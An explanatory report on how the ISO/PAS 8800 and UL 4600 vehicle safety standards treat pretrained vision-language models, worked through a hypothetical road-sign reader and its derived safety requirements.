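# How ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 treat pretrained and foundation models

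## Pretrained models in vehicles and the standards that apply

ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 are voluntary safety standards for vehicles that rely on artificial intelligence (AI). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. UL Standards & Engagement, an American standards body, published the third and current edition of UL 4600 in March 2023. Both standards require a manufacturer to argue, with evidence, that its product is acceptably safe. Makers of cars and robots now build their products with large AI models that another company trained for general use, and that company holds much of the evidence they need, such as what data went into the model.

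### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Developers of automated driving used to train a separate network for each job, such as finding pedestrians, tracking cars, or noticing when a light turned green. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how these separate networks became unmaintainable as the company's driverless taxi service grew, and why Waymo moved to fewer, larger models.

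In pretraining, a model provider trains one network on broad data, often text and images from the web, before anyone has decided what product it will serve. The result is called a pretrained model, or a foundation model if it is large and meant to be adapted to many tasks. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of examples for one task. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* that software developers like this approach because it is quick and reduces training costs, but that it brings its own safety problems, including leaked data and biased outputs.

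Two kinds of pretrained model matter most for driving. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. Shown a photograph of a junction and asked what the police officer wants, it might answer that she is holding back traffic from the left. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also outputs actions. Alpamayo is a family of VLAs that the chip maker NVIDIA (2026) offers to developers of automated vehicles. Its VLM, Cosmos, takes camera video and the car's recent motion and writes a short causal explanation of what the car should do. A second, smaller network turns the VLM's internal representation into a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. To train the system, NVIDIA assembled driving clips with written explanations, fine-tuned the model on them, and then used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make the explanation and the path agree.

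### How a pretrained model enters a product

The most direct way to use a pretrained model is to run it on board the vehicle. The integrator, meaning the vehicle maker, robot maker or system supplier that builds the model into a product, can leave the weights unchanged and train only a small network on top (a frozen model), or it can fine-tune the weights on driving data. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "Driving VLM" that was trained using Gemini, the general model of Waymo's sister company Google, and fine-tuned on Waymo's driving data. "Trained using Gemini" could mean that the network started from Gemini's weights or that it learned from Gemini's outputs, and the difference matters when tracing the source of an error.

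Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes beside it may be physically clear, so a system that looks only for free space would drive on, but the VLM can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around or choose another road. Waymo says VLMs reason well about scenes but are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness, so it does not let the VLM steer and uses a faster network that combines camera, lidar and radar for immediate reactions. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car on the road cannot refresh and try again. Speed, at least, may be less of a fixed limit than Waymo's position suggests, since NVIDIA reports urban road tests in which an early Alpamayo model ran on the vehicle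 with a delay of 99 milliseconds.

Size is another obstacle. Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters and filled most of the memory of an 80-gigabyte data-centre processor in one of NVIDIA's configurations. Developers get round this by distillation, in which they run the large model (the teacher) over many driving scenes, record its outputs or internal features, and train a smaller student network to reproduce them. NVIDIA intends Alpamayo for this use rather than for running in production cars. Its January 2026 announcement lists Jaguar Land Rover, Lucid and Uber as interested companies, which does not mean that any of them has a product on sale that uses it. Waymo also distils its large models into smaller ones for the car. The vehicle doesn't need to contain any of the teacher's weights after distillation, but the student can reproduce the teacher's mistakes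 as well as its skill.

An integrator can also leave the model on the provider's servers and query it over a network. The clearest example for driving control is Talk2Drive, a research prototype that transcribes a driver's spoken request, passes the text to a language model and runs the driving script that the model selects. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, a study from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) ran Talk2Drive with four general-purpose models. The fastest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, took 1.8 seconds on average from speech to command. A car at 50 km/h covers about 25 metres in that time. Newer models have not made this approach roadworthy either. In *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude*, Walford (2026) reports that three researchers had leading language models drive a Toyota Corolla through a course of cones in a parking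 lot, and the car advanced in short lurches.

Finally, a pretrained model can influence a vehicle without running in it, as an offline tool that labels training data. NVIDIA's auto-labeller takes raw driving clips, identifies the manoeuvres and the key moments, and has a VLM write the causal explanation for each, with no human annotator. The user chooses the VLM, which can be a hosted commercial model or a local copy of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family. NVIDIA claims that automatic labelling cuts annotation from months to days. Training treats the labels as correct, so if the VLM consistently misdescribed a certain gesture, the vehicle's networks would learn the error.

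### A road-sign reader

A hypothetical carmaker is developing a Level 4 automated driving system, which drives without human supervision inside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed for. Its ODD covers the main roads of two cities in any weather except snow. Maps and conventional neural networks are enough for permanent signs. Temporary roadwork signs and police officers' hand signals are harder because they are rare and varied, and often contradict everything else in view. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a Waymo researcher showed a junction where the traffic light was red but a traffic controller was waving cars through.

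The carmaker therefore downloads an open-weight VLM, a model whose provider publishes the weights but not necessarily the training data. It fine-tunes the model on its own labelled images of signs and officers and installs it in the car. The VLM receives camera images and a fixed question, and returns one of four messages: stop, proceed, lane closed, or no instruction. The planning software combines that message with its other inputs. A false "proceed" is more dangerous than a false "stop" because it can send the car into crossing traffic. Waymo's use of a VLM to interpret officers' signals is a close real-world parallel, except that Waymo and the developer of Gemini belong to the same group. The carmaker here has no such tie to its provider, which trained the model to answer questions about images of any kind.

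### Four standards

Four documents are relevant to the road-sign reader. All are voluntary, but a customer can write them into a contract and a regulator can refer to them.

**ISO 26262** covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems in road vehicles malfunction. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) sets out this scope and explains that the standard adapts IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. The current edition dates from December 2018. Engineers grade each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. The grade, an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, sets how rigorous the safety work must be. ISO 26262 would apply if a memory fault corrupted the VLM's weights and the car then ignored an officer. It would be of little help if the weights were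 intact and the model misread the officer. The scope of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), a draft of the next edition that went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026, explicitly excludes nominal performance, meaning how well systems do their job when nothing has failed.

**ISO 21448**, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), published in June 2022, covers the misreading. Its central term is functional insufficiency, a limit in what a system can do that leads to harm even though nothing is broken. The standard divides these limits into insufficiencies of specification and insufficiencies of performance. If the carmaker never listed school crossing guards among the people whose signals count, the specification is insufficient. If it did list them but the VLM mistakes a raised palm for a greeting, the insufficiency is one of performance.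 The standard covers driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5, including communication with a back office that can affect the vehicle's decisions, so hosting a model remotely does not by itself exclude it.

The other two documents centre on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the road-sign reader, the top claim might be that the car is acceptably safe on the main roads of the two cities. A supporting claim would be that the car obeys police signals, and this would rest in turn on a claim that the VLM returns a false "proceed" less often than some stated rate. Test results would support the rate, but a list of completed tests is not a safety case, because the argument also needs a reason to think that the test images resemble what the car will meet. An assessor could challenge that reasoning if every officer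 in the images wore a summer uniform. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) likewise calls for both evidence and reasoning behind each claim.

**ISO/PAS 8800**, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in series-production road vehicles. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue sooner than a full International Standard. Engineers can check ordinary software against a written specification, but nobody can specify in pixels what makes an image contain a car. As the National Academies point out, the data specify what a learned component should do, and they never cover every input. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore sets out a safety life cycle for AI, in which work on requirements, data, testing and operation feeds an assurance argument, the part of the safety case that concerns the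 AI. It offers principles for building that argument project by project, on the grounds that AI uses vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. This gives an integrator room to justify an unusual component, but leaves an assessor fewer detailed requirements to check it against.

A full ISO 8800 series, the successor to ISO/PAS 8800, is at an early stage. ISO registered the first two parts on 7 October 2026. According to the scope of ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), later parts are expected to cover particular AI methods such as machine learning. DIN, the German standards institute, also lists a planned ISO report, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026), with a start date in June 2026.

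**UL 4600** covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, and its safety case must address the whole product. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) calls this the "item", which includes infrastructure and support services that materially affect safety. The third edition added autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard relies largely on prompt elements, which are list items that the safety case must consider, each with a stated degree of obligation. UL describes these lists as non-exhaustive and its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, so a team that had answered every prompt could still have an inadequate case. An example safety case may help, and the committee responsible for the standard met in April 2026 to discuss proposals that included an annex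 containing one. CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the US consumer product safety regulator, lists the meeting under voluntary standards.

The documents overlap, and a carmaker may well use all four. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), a paper from the engineering society SAE, treats ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient by themselves for higher levels of automation, and UL 4600 as one of the frameworks that fill the gap.

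### Upstream and downstream assurance

All four standards belong to a tradition that judges safety in a context of use. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this downstream safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. For a self-driving car, the context includes road layout, speed limits and weather. They contrast downstream safety with upstream safety, the usual concern of people who work on frontier AI. Upstream safety concerns the properties of a general model apart from any one application, such as whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

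Their distinction between upstream and downstream assurance depends on which hazards people examine. For a bought-in model, it helps to also distinguish them by which organisation does the work. The provider then carries out upstream assurance of the general model, and the integrator carries out downstream assurance of its use in one product. Feakins and colleagues come close to this reading when they define an upstream model as one whose data and training decisions the downstream developer does not control.

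For the road-sign reader, the provider's upstream tests might show that the VLM refuses to help with weapons and scores well on general picture questions. Neither result gives the rate at which the model mistakes a wave for a stop signal in the rain. The carmaker can measure that rate, but it may not be able to find out whether its test images were in the pretraining data. If they were, the measured error rate would be too low. Fine-tuning further complicates the division between provider and carmaker, because the car no longer runs the weights the provider tested. The carmaker also can't assume that its additional training affects only how the model reads signs. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning on seemingly harmless data can have unintended consequences.

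## Where a pretrained model fits in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 has no heading that mentions pretrained, foundation or generative models. An integrator that builds one into a car has to work out from general provisions which parts of the standard apply, and this depends mostly on where the model runs.

### Scope

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles. It excludes mopeds and special equipment, such as systems designed for drivers with disabilities. Under ISO's published scope statement, the AI elements within the vehicle include both the AI system and its trained model. The statement does not distinguish between models the carmaker trained and models it downloaded, so it covers the sign reader's VLM.

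ISO/PAS 8800 only partly covers AI outside the vehicle. It covers interactions with outside elements that can affect safety, such as an external system that detects objects for the car, but not the development of those elements. Engineers who develop them may still use the standard as a reference where their own field has no guidance. If the VLM ran on the provider's servers, the carmaker would have to deal with late or wrong answers under ISO/PAS 8800, but building the model would be out of scope, even though the possible collision at the junction would be the same as if the model ran in the car.

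The scope statement doesn't specify when development begins, even for a model that runs on board. The provider pretrained the VLM before it was part of any vehicle. Development could include pretraining, because the resulting weights are now in the car, or it could start when the carmaker begins fine-tuning.

The standard focuses on the principles of established kinds of machine learning, not the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. It also gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, including those for automatic labelling.

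According to ISO's introduction to the standard, its guidance is relevant wherever engineers can foreseeably allocate a safety requirement to the AI, whether the AI performs the function itself or serves as a safety mechanism for something else. A low grade under ISO 26262 does not exempt a component from ISO/PAS 8800. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, examined a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Their ISO 26262 analysis assigned no ASIL to unintended activation, because the driver remains responsible. But the AI that checks the car's location could mistake an ordinary road for the motorway beside it, offer the feature there and so contribute to a collision. The engineers conclude that such a component needs a full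 ISO 21448 assessment, and that following ISO/PAS 8800 becomes essential if the assessment finds a hazard. On that reasoning, the carmaker could not exempt the sign reader merely because the planning software makes the final decision.

*Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, a webinar for engineers (Mickle and Nelson, 2025), gives the standard's definition of AI safety as the absence of unreasonable risk due to AI errors caused by faults and functional insufficiencies. The harm is limited to physical injury or damage to health, so a provider's upstream tests of a model may have little relevance to it.

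### AI systems, components and models

ISO/PAS 8800 divides AI-based functions into levels. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains them using a network that estimates the charge of a car battery. The top level is the AI system, which contains one or more AI components. A component may be an AI model, such as a trained network with its weights, or a step that prepares the model's input or processes its output. The AI system is part of a larger vehicle system that uses its results, called the encompassing system.

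In the road-sign reader, the AI model is the fine-tuned VLM. One conventional program crops the camera images before the VLM receives them, and another checks that the answer is one of the four permitted messages. These two programs and the VLM make up the AI system, which is part of the automated driving system. Engineers would develop the VLM and the AI system as a whole under ISO/PAS 8800. Skoglund and colleagues point out that a conventional pre-processing step stays under ISO 26262 even when it is part of an AI system.

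This scheme separates parts by function, but a pretrained model also raises the question of who made each part. The sign reader's weights form a single AI model, but they are partly the provider's work and partly the carmaker's. Fine-tuning can change any of the weights, so the carmaker cannot identify some as the provider's component and others as its own.

### From root cause to hazard

The standard uses a causal model to explain how a weakness in an AI model leads to danger on the road. A root cause leaves the AI model with an insufficiency. Certain inputs, called triggering conditions, expose the insufficiency, and the model produces a wrong output. If nothing later in the system compensates for that output, the vehicle may behave hazardously. Mickle and Nelson list three kinds of root cause: problems with the data (clause 11), problems with the design (clause 10) and gaps in the requirements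 (clause 9).

An earlier version of this reasoning appears in Burton's *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022). Burton adapted a general account of how faults spread through computer systems, and described measures that either remove causes during design or catch errors during operation. He developed the model with supervised learning in mind, where training examples are labelled with the right answer, but expected the principles to be adaptable to other kinds of learning.

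Suppose an officer raises an illuminated baton at night to stop the car, but the VLM returns "proceed", the planning software accepts this output, and the car enters the junction. The root cause might be that the carmaker's fine-tuning images contained no batons, in which case its engineers could find the gap and collect more images. But the same wrong output could also come from pretraining, if thousands of web pictures of people waving glow sticks at concerts had taught the network to associate the gesture with encouragement. More fine-tuning images might still correct the output, but the carmaker would not know what else the network had learned from those pictures.

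### The AI safety life cycle

Safety work on the AI begins with the requirements that the encompassing system's engineers allocate to it. Abbaspour and colleagues summarise the life cycle that follows as iterative. Developers start the assurance argument and refine the requirements, prepare data and build the model, then verify and validate it. Once the vehicle is in service, they monitor the AI and re-approve any modified version before release.

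Developers must also report problems back to the team responsible for the encompassing system. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI, quotes two situations that they must report: the AI system does not fully meet its requirements, or it meets them only for part of its input space, the range of inputs it is meant to handle. If the sign reader proved unreliable after dark, for instance, the carmaker could remove night driving from the ODD or add another way of detecting officers. An integrator can therefore use a pretrained model with known weaknesses, provided that the integrator can determine how far they extend and design the rest of the vehicle around them.

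The life cycle fits the provider's part of the work less well. Hawkins quotes a requirement that developers train AI models on the training dataset and evaluate them on the validation dataset. The carmaker can do both when it fine-tunes, but pretraining finished before its project began. Feakins and colleagues say this challenges the industry norm of assuring a machine-learning component through its whole life, from data collection to testing. A carmaker could previously require a supplier to follow such a process, but the developer of a general-purpose model may never have considered its use in cars.

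Clause 10 is a more workable starting point for the carmaker. Hawkins reports that it requires a justification that the selected AI technologies and methods can meet the safety requirements. The carmaker would have to explain why a general VLM is a suitable basis for reading officers' signals.

### A method built for supervised learning

Clause 9 covers how to derive AI safety requirements, and its detailed method, in 9.5, is explicitly for supervised machine learning. Section 9.5 takes up about ten of the clause's fifteen pages, according to ISO's published contents list. Annex B provides an example assurance argument. In ISO's more detailed contents list for an August 2024 draft, the main part of that annex is titled "Assurance argument pattern for supervised machine learning".

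Large language models, including those inside VLMs, instead get most of their abilities from pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. No one specifies a driving task for this training, such as how to respond to a police officer in the rain, so requirements for the data can't be derived from one.

A contents list is limited evidence, since the text under a heading such as "Types of AI models" could discuss pretraining even if the heading doesn't mention it. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the standard's provisions on datasets apply to semi-supervised and unsupervised learning as well as supervised learning. The carmaker's own fine-tuning is supervised, because each image is labelled with the correct message. The method in 9.5 can therefore handle the task that the carmaker adds to the VLM, even though it is a poor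 match for the earlier training.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) compares several standards and finds that ISO/PAS 8800 has the most comprehensive guidance on machine-learning risks. The paper still concludes that the standards do not fully cover the limitations of deep neural networks, because those limitations are so varied.

### Transfer learning, distillation and development frameworks

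The entries closest to pretrained models are in Annex G, which collects architectural and development measures. The 2024 draft lists transfer learning, in which developers start from a network trained for another purpose, as one of several safety measures for training. Judging by ISO's page numbers, the entry is at most about a page long. Knowledge distillation, also called the teacher-student model, has a similarly short entry under considerations about the target execution environment, the hardware and software that will run the model. This placement suggests that the drafters saw distillation mainly as a way to fit a network onto a smaller processor.

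ISO marks all eight annexes, including Annex G, as informative, which means they offer guidance that a company need not follow to claim conformity with the standard. Clause 10, however, requires developers to define sufficient measures for meeting the safety requirements and to argue that their chosen combination of measures is effective. If the carmaker ignored the entry on transfer learning, it would still have to make that argument for its fine-tuned VLM.

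Hawkins gives an example of the argument for an ordinary network, in which developers build a road-sign detector starting from a network in an autonomous truck's perception system. He justifies the reuse by arguing that both vehicles encounter similar enough driving scenes that the old weights are close to those the new detector needs. The developers save time and computing costs without, in his judgement, compromising the safety requirements. A carmaker could not simply repeat this reasoning for a web-trained VLM, because the truck network had a known driving task and comparable inputs, while the VLM may have learned from film stills, advertisements and cartoons as well as street scenes.

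Clause 15 covers confidence in AI development frameworks and in software tools used to develop AI models. A framework is usually a library, such as PyTorch, that engineers use to define and train networks. The clause is only about five pages long, and its headings also cover tools that support the AI safety life cycle and principles for training and evaluation. It would be a mistake for the carmaker to treat the downloaded VLM as a kind of framework, even though it is a third-party starting point for development. A faulty framework can damage a model during training, but the pretrained weights become part of the model that interprets the officer's signal.

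The following table applies the wording of ISO's scope statement to the ways a pretrained model can enter a product. The statement does not list these ways, so the table is an interpretation.

| Use of the pretrained model | Position under ISO/PAS 8800 | Consequence for the integrator |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on board, frozen or fine-tuned | In scope | The argument must cover the whole model, including weights that the provider trained |
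| Teaches a smaller on-board model | Student in scope; teacher closest to a development tool | The student needs its own evidence, and the teacher's errors are a possible root cause |
| Runs on the provider's servers | Interaction in scope; development outside | The vehicle must cope with wrong, late or missing answers |
| Labels training data offline | Tool | Clause 15 covers tools in general, but the standard has no specific guidelines for tools that use AI |

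### From a hazard to a requirement on the model

Engineers analyse hazards for the vehicle under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, and pass the resulting safety requirements to the AI system. In Hawkins's example, they use this analysis to set a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. They then consider how many signs the car will meet, how many camera frames will show each sign and how much distance the car needs to stop. From these, they derive a requirement that the detector correctly identify stop signs in 95% of frames in which one is present within 80 metres. Further requirements limit false detections, which could cause sudden braking, and errors in a sign's estimated position.

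Hawkins next translates these requirements into a measure that developers can use in training and testing, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score reflects how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how closely the boxes it draws match the signs. Developers have to justify the translation, because a good combined score could hide a poor result on one of the original requirements.

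The same steps apply to the sign reader, here with invented numbers. The hazard is that the car enters a junction against an officer's stop signal and hits crossing traffic. Suppose the vehicle-level analysis sets a limit of one such entry per million hours of driving, and officers stop the car about once every 100 hours. The car will then face about 10,000 stop signals in a million hours and may wrongly enter after only one of them. Suppose also that a separate network that detects crossing traffic would keep the car out of the junction nine out of ten times when the sign reader is wrong. The sign reader may then report "proceed" at no more than 1 in 1,000 stop signals.

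The VLM examines many frames during each encounter, and the planning software might act on "proceed" only after three such answers in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, an error rate of 1 in 10 per frame would produce three wrong answers in a row only once in 1,000. But the frames show the same officer in the same light, and a model that misreads the first will probably misread the others. The carmaker should therefore set the limit per encounter. Similarly, a detector could meet Hawkins's 95% requirement while missing every frame of one stop sign in twenty. Burton suggests that requirements can also restrict the number of successive errors.

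The resulting requirement could read: "When an officer within 40 metres signals the car to stop, the AI system shall report 'proceed' in no more than 1 in 1,000 encounters." A second requirement has to limit false "stop" messages, or a model that always answered "stop" would pass. The carmaker would also specify the conditions in which both must hold, such as rain, glare and partly hidden officers. Restricting the VLM to four messages makes these requirements much easier to write, because if it could answer in free text, the carmaker would first have to decide which of countless sentences count as errors.

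Burton expresses the general idea as a contract. Let *i* be an input, here one encounter with an officer, and let *M(i)* be the system's output. *A(i)* states the assumptions, for example that the officer is within 40 metres and the camera is working. *G* states the guarantee, that the system does not report "proceed" when the officer signals stop. The ideal condition is:

for every *i*, if *A(i)* holds, then *G(i, M(i))* holds.

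Nobody can prove this for every possible encounter, so Burton replaces it with a probability:

P(*G* holds, given that *A* holds) ≥ *AC*.

*AC* is the acceptance criterion, which in the sign-reader example is 0.999 for encounters in which an officer signals stop. The probability depends on how often each kind of encounter occurs in the ODD, and no one knows that distribution exactly. A failure rate measured on test images can therefore only approximate the rate on the road.

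The contract does not refer to how the model was trained, so the carmaker can apply it unchanged to a downloaded VLM. But Burton does not expect measured failure rates to be sufficient in most cases. He also wants evidence about the insufficiencies inside the model, which is harder to produce when another company made many of the decisions that caused them. Hawkins reports that under ISO/PAS 8800, each refined requirement must trace either to a safety requirement, assumption or critical scenario, or to a possible root cause or triggering condition. The carmaker can therefore trace the 1-in-1,000 limit to the hazard at the junction even if it knows little about the pretraining data.

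Some requirements are hard to express purely as numbers. In an example from Mickle and Nelson, the probability that a network misses a nearby pedestrian twice in a row must be less than one in a million per hour. Developers may be unable to compute this probability over a complex input space, so Mickle and Nelson combine a numerical test target with a qualitative requirement that the data contain sufficiently diverse pedestrians. For the sign reader, a similar requirement might be that the data include officers with different builds, uniforms and signalling styles.

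### Where the vehicle-level target comes from

The calculation for the sign reader depended on convenient assumptions about the frequency of officers and the other network's nine-in-ten success rate. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (SIFAD; Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) argues that the standards give too little help with deriving error rates for an AI component from the acceptable risk for the vehicle. The paper describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without requiring the driver to watch the road. It objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already derived these error rates using ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which in its view do not supply a usable method at Level 3 and above. ISO 21448 suggests breaking the target down but is vague about how.

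Their own approach is to measure the uncertainty in each component and use simulation to estimate its effect on the vehicle. In one simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. If their failures are independent, the estimated probability that the system misses a pedestrian is about 1 in 90,000. Supporting the same estimate by testing the whole system would take around 100,000 successful stops. This reduction in testing depends on the failures being independent, which would be doubtful if two of the networks had started from the same pretrained weights.

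Published applications of ISO/PAS 8800 partly support the criticism. Hawkins does not show the calculation from missed signs per 1,000 miles to 95% of frames. Abbaspour and colleagues use the hands-off feature as an example and allow its location check one false classification in ten hours, which is one per 1,000 kilometres at 100 km/h. They also mention one undesired event per million kilometres as a possible vehicle-level target. Most false classifications would not lead to such an event, but the example does not show that only one in a thousand would. Abbaspour and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept and propose tightening the requirements whenever tests reveal too much risk.

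The problem affects any AI component at this level of automation, including one the carmaker trained from scratch. A pretrained model makes it harder for the provider and carmaker to share the work, because the provider cannot design for a target that depends on the car's ODD and its other sensors. The carmaker has to derive the target and then find out whether a finished model can meet it.

### Related documents and the revision

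Annex B of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving systems, covers AI. ISO describes the annex as an application of ISO/PAS 8800 to such systems, so it is relevant to the sign reader. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023), a set of slides from when the annex was being drafted, gives its title as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI – application to automated driving systems". The mention of cybersecurity goes beyond ISO/PAS 8800, which tells developers to consider adversarial attacks but leaves cybersecurity itself out of scope. An adversarial attack on a VLM might be a placard printed with words meant to influence its answer.

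ISO/IEC TS 22440 is a planned specification on functional safety and AI for all industries. Mickle and Nelson expect it to replace ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report that classifies AI partly by how far existing safety standards can handle it. Class I covers AI for which an existing standard such as ISO 26262 is sufficient. A large VLM would hardly qualify, but ISO/PAS 8800 does not explicitly use these classes, so failing to qualify would not by itself change the carmaker's obligations. A separate part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (2024), is to contain examples of application.

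ISO/PAS 8800 is due for replacement, and ISO has listed it as "to be revised" since 10 February 2026. One proposed successor, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026), would have been another Publicly Available Specification and repeated the 2024 scope statement. ISO recorded that proposal as abandoned on 16 March 2026. The two projects ISO registered in October are for full International Standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define the terms and concepts for the new series, and Part 2 of the new series will set general requirements for any AI technology.

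The scope statements for these projects do not mention pretrained models. They also omit the 2024 scope's exclusions of AI development outside the vehicle and of specific guidelines for AI-based tools, perhaps only because early project entries are brief. If the final standards also omit these exclusions, the new series could cover more of the work behind hosted models and automatic labellers.

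## What UL 4600 asks about machine learning and bought-in components

UL 4600 starts from the finished product, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 starts from the requirements that vehicle engineers pass down to an AI system. Under UL 4600, the company that builds the product has to account for everything that affects safety, including parts made by other companies, so a downloaded model is part of the safety case from the beginning. But the standard's basic content dates from 2019 and 2020, before carmakers began putting VLMs into vehicles, and it is clearer about what an integrator must argue than about how to argue it for such a model.

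### A standard for the argument

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer and the lead technical contributor to UL 4600, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that its drafters were standardising the safety case, not the product. Developers may choose any sensors, computers and software, but their safety case has to cover the topics the standard prescribes, such as risk analysis, testing and data integrity. The first edition, Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), required a few specific documents, including a hazard log, but no overall design process. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, told Mobility Engineering: "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it." According to Underwriters Laboratories' *Intent and key principles*, the standard also doesn't set an acceptable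 level of risk or pass/fail criteria.

UL 4600's definitions of "safe" and "acceptable" both depend on the safety case, which the developer writes. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), "safe" means that the risk remaining after mitigation is acceptable for the item as a whole, as defined in the safety case. "Acceptable" means sufficient to achieve the overall risk set in the safety case. An assessor could check whether the sign reader's limit of one false "proceed" in 1,000 encounters follows from the carmaker's target for the whole car, but UL 4600 gives no number for judging the target itself.

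UL 4600's whole-product approach extends to offboard functions that help control the vehicle, and the third edition's scope statement gives cloud-based route planning as an example (UL, 2023). If the VLM ran on the provider's servers, it would be part of the item and the safety case would have to cover it. ISO/PAS 8800, by contrast, leaves the development of such a model out of scope. UL 4600's wider scope doesn't give the carmaker any more information, though. The carmaker can at least examine and freeze weights it has downloaded, but a provider can change a hosted model between trips.

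### Prompt elements and how to decline one

Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement followed by a list of prompt elements. Examples in Mobility Engineering range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre marks on a freshly paved black road. Koopman describes the items as things a team might not otherwise have thought of.

UL 4600 grades every prompt element as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Broadly, every safety case must deal with the mandatory elements. A developer may set aside a required element only if it does not apply to the product at all, such as a prompt about lidar for a car without lidar. The developer must state a reason for setting aside a highly recommended element. Recommended elements are optional.

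To deal with a prompt element, the developer has to consider it and argue that the risk is acceptable, even if the product does not cope perfectly with the situation the element describes. Often the easiest way is to exclude the situation from the ODD, but the developer must then argue that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk. In UL's example, a company that excludes snow still has to deal with snowfall that nobody forecast. It might argue that the vehicle can stop safely in its lane, and show that snow is rare enough locally for the risk of these stops to be acceptable.

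The same kind of exclusion would be harder to justify for the sign reader. If its maker could not find enough evidence for the VLM, it could exclude junctions where an officer is directing traffic, but an officer may step into any junction after a crash, and no map will show this in advance. The car would still have to notice the officer in order to stop, which is part of the ability the maker was trying to do without. In the earlier example, officers stop a car about once every 100 hours, so a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would meet about 100 such signals daily. The argument that works for freak snowfall would not work for events this frequent.

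### The machine-learning provisions

UL 4600 covers machine learning in section 8, together with the other functions that let a vehicle drive itself. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) examined the voting draft and found claims about sensing, perception and machine learning in sections 8.3 to 8.5. Manufacturers must support each claim with arguments and evidence, but they have some freedom to choose which kind. For example, the evidence for section 8.4.1, on whether perception performs acceptably, must include at least the rates of false negatives (objects the system misses) and false positives (objects it reports that are not there), and manufacturers can add other relevant metrics. In a letter to NIST, the US standards agency, UL (2021) identified section 8.5.6 as the part that specifically addresses the use of AI in autonomous products.

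The third edition's scope also covers the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, including machine-learning training data. It doesn't distinguish between data the developer collected and data another company used years earlier. On a plain reading, the safety case for the sign reader has to address the web pictures from which the VLM first learned what a raised arm means.

A claim such as "the car obeys police signals" applies to a pretrained model without adjustment, as Burton's contract does. But UL 4600's scope also requires the carmaker to deal with biased pretraining data, even if the carmaker has no access to that data.

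### Tools, off-the-shelf and legacy components

UL 4600 covers tools, commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) components and legacy components in one chapter, as does Koopman's *The UL 4600 Guidebook* (2022). The developer buys a COTS component as it is and carries a legacy component over from an earlier product. In all these cases, the developer relies on something that was not made for the current product and its safety case.

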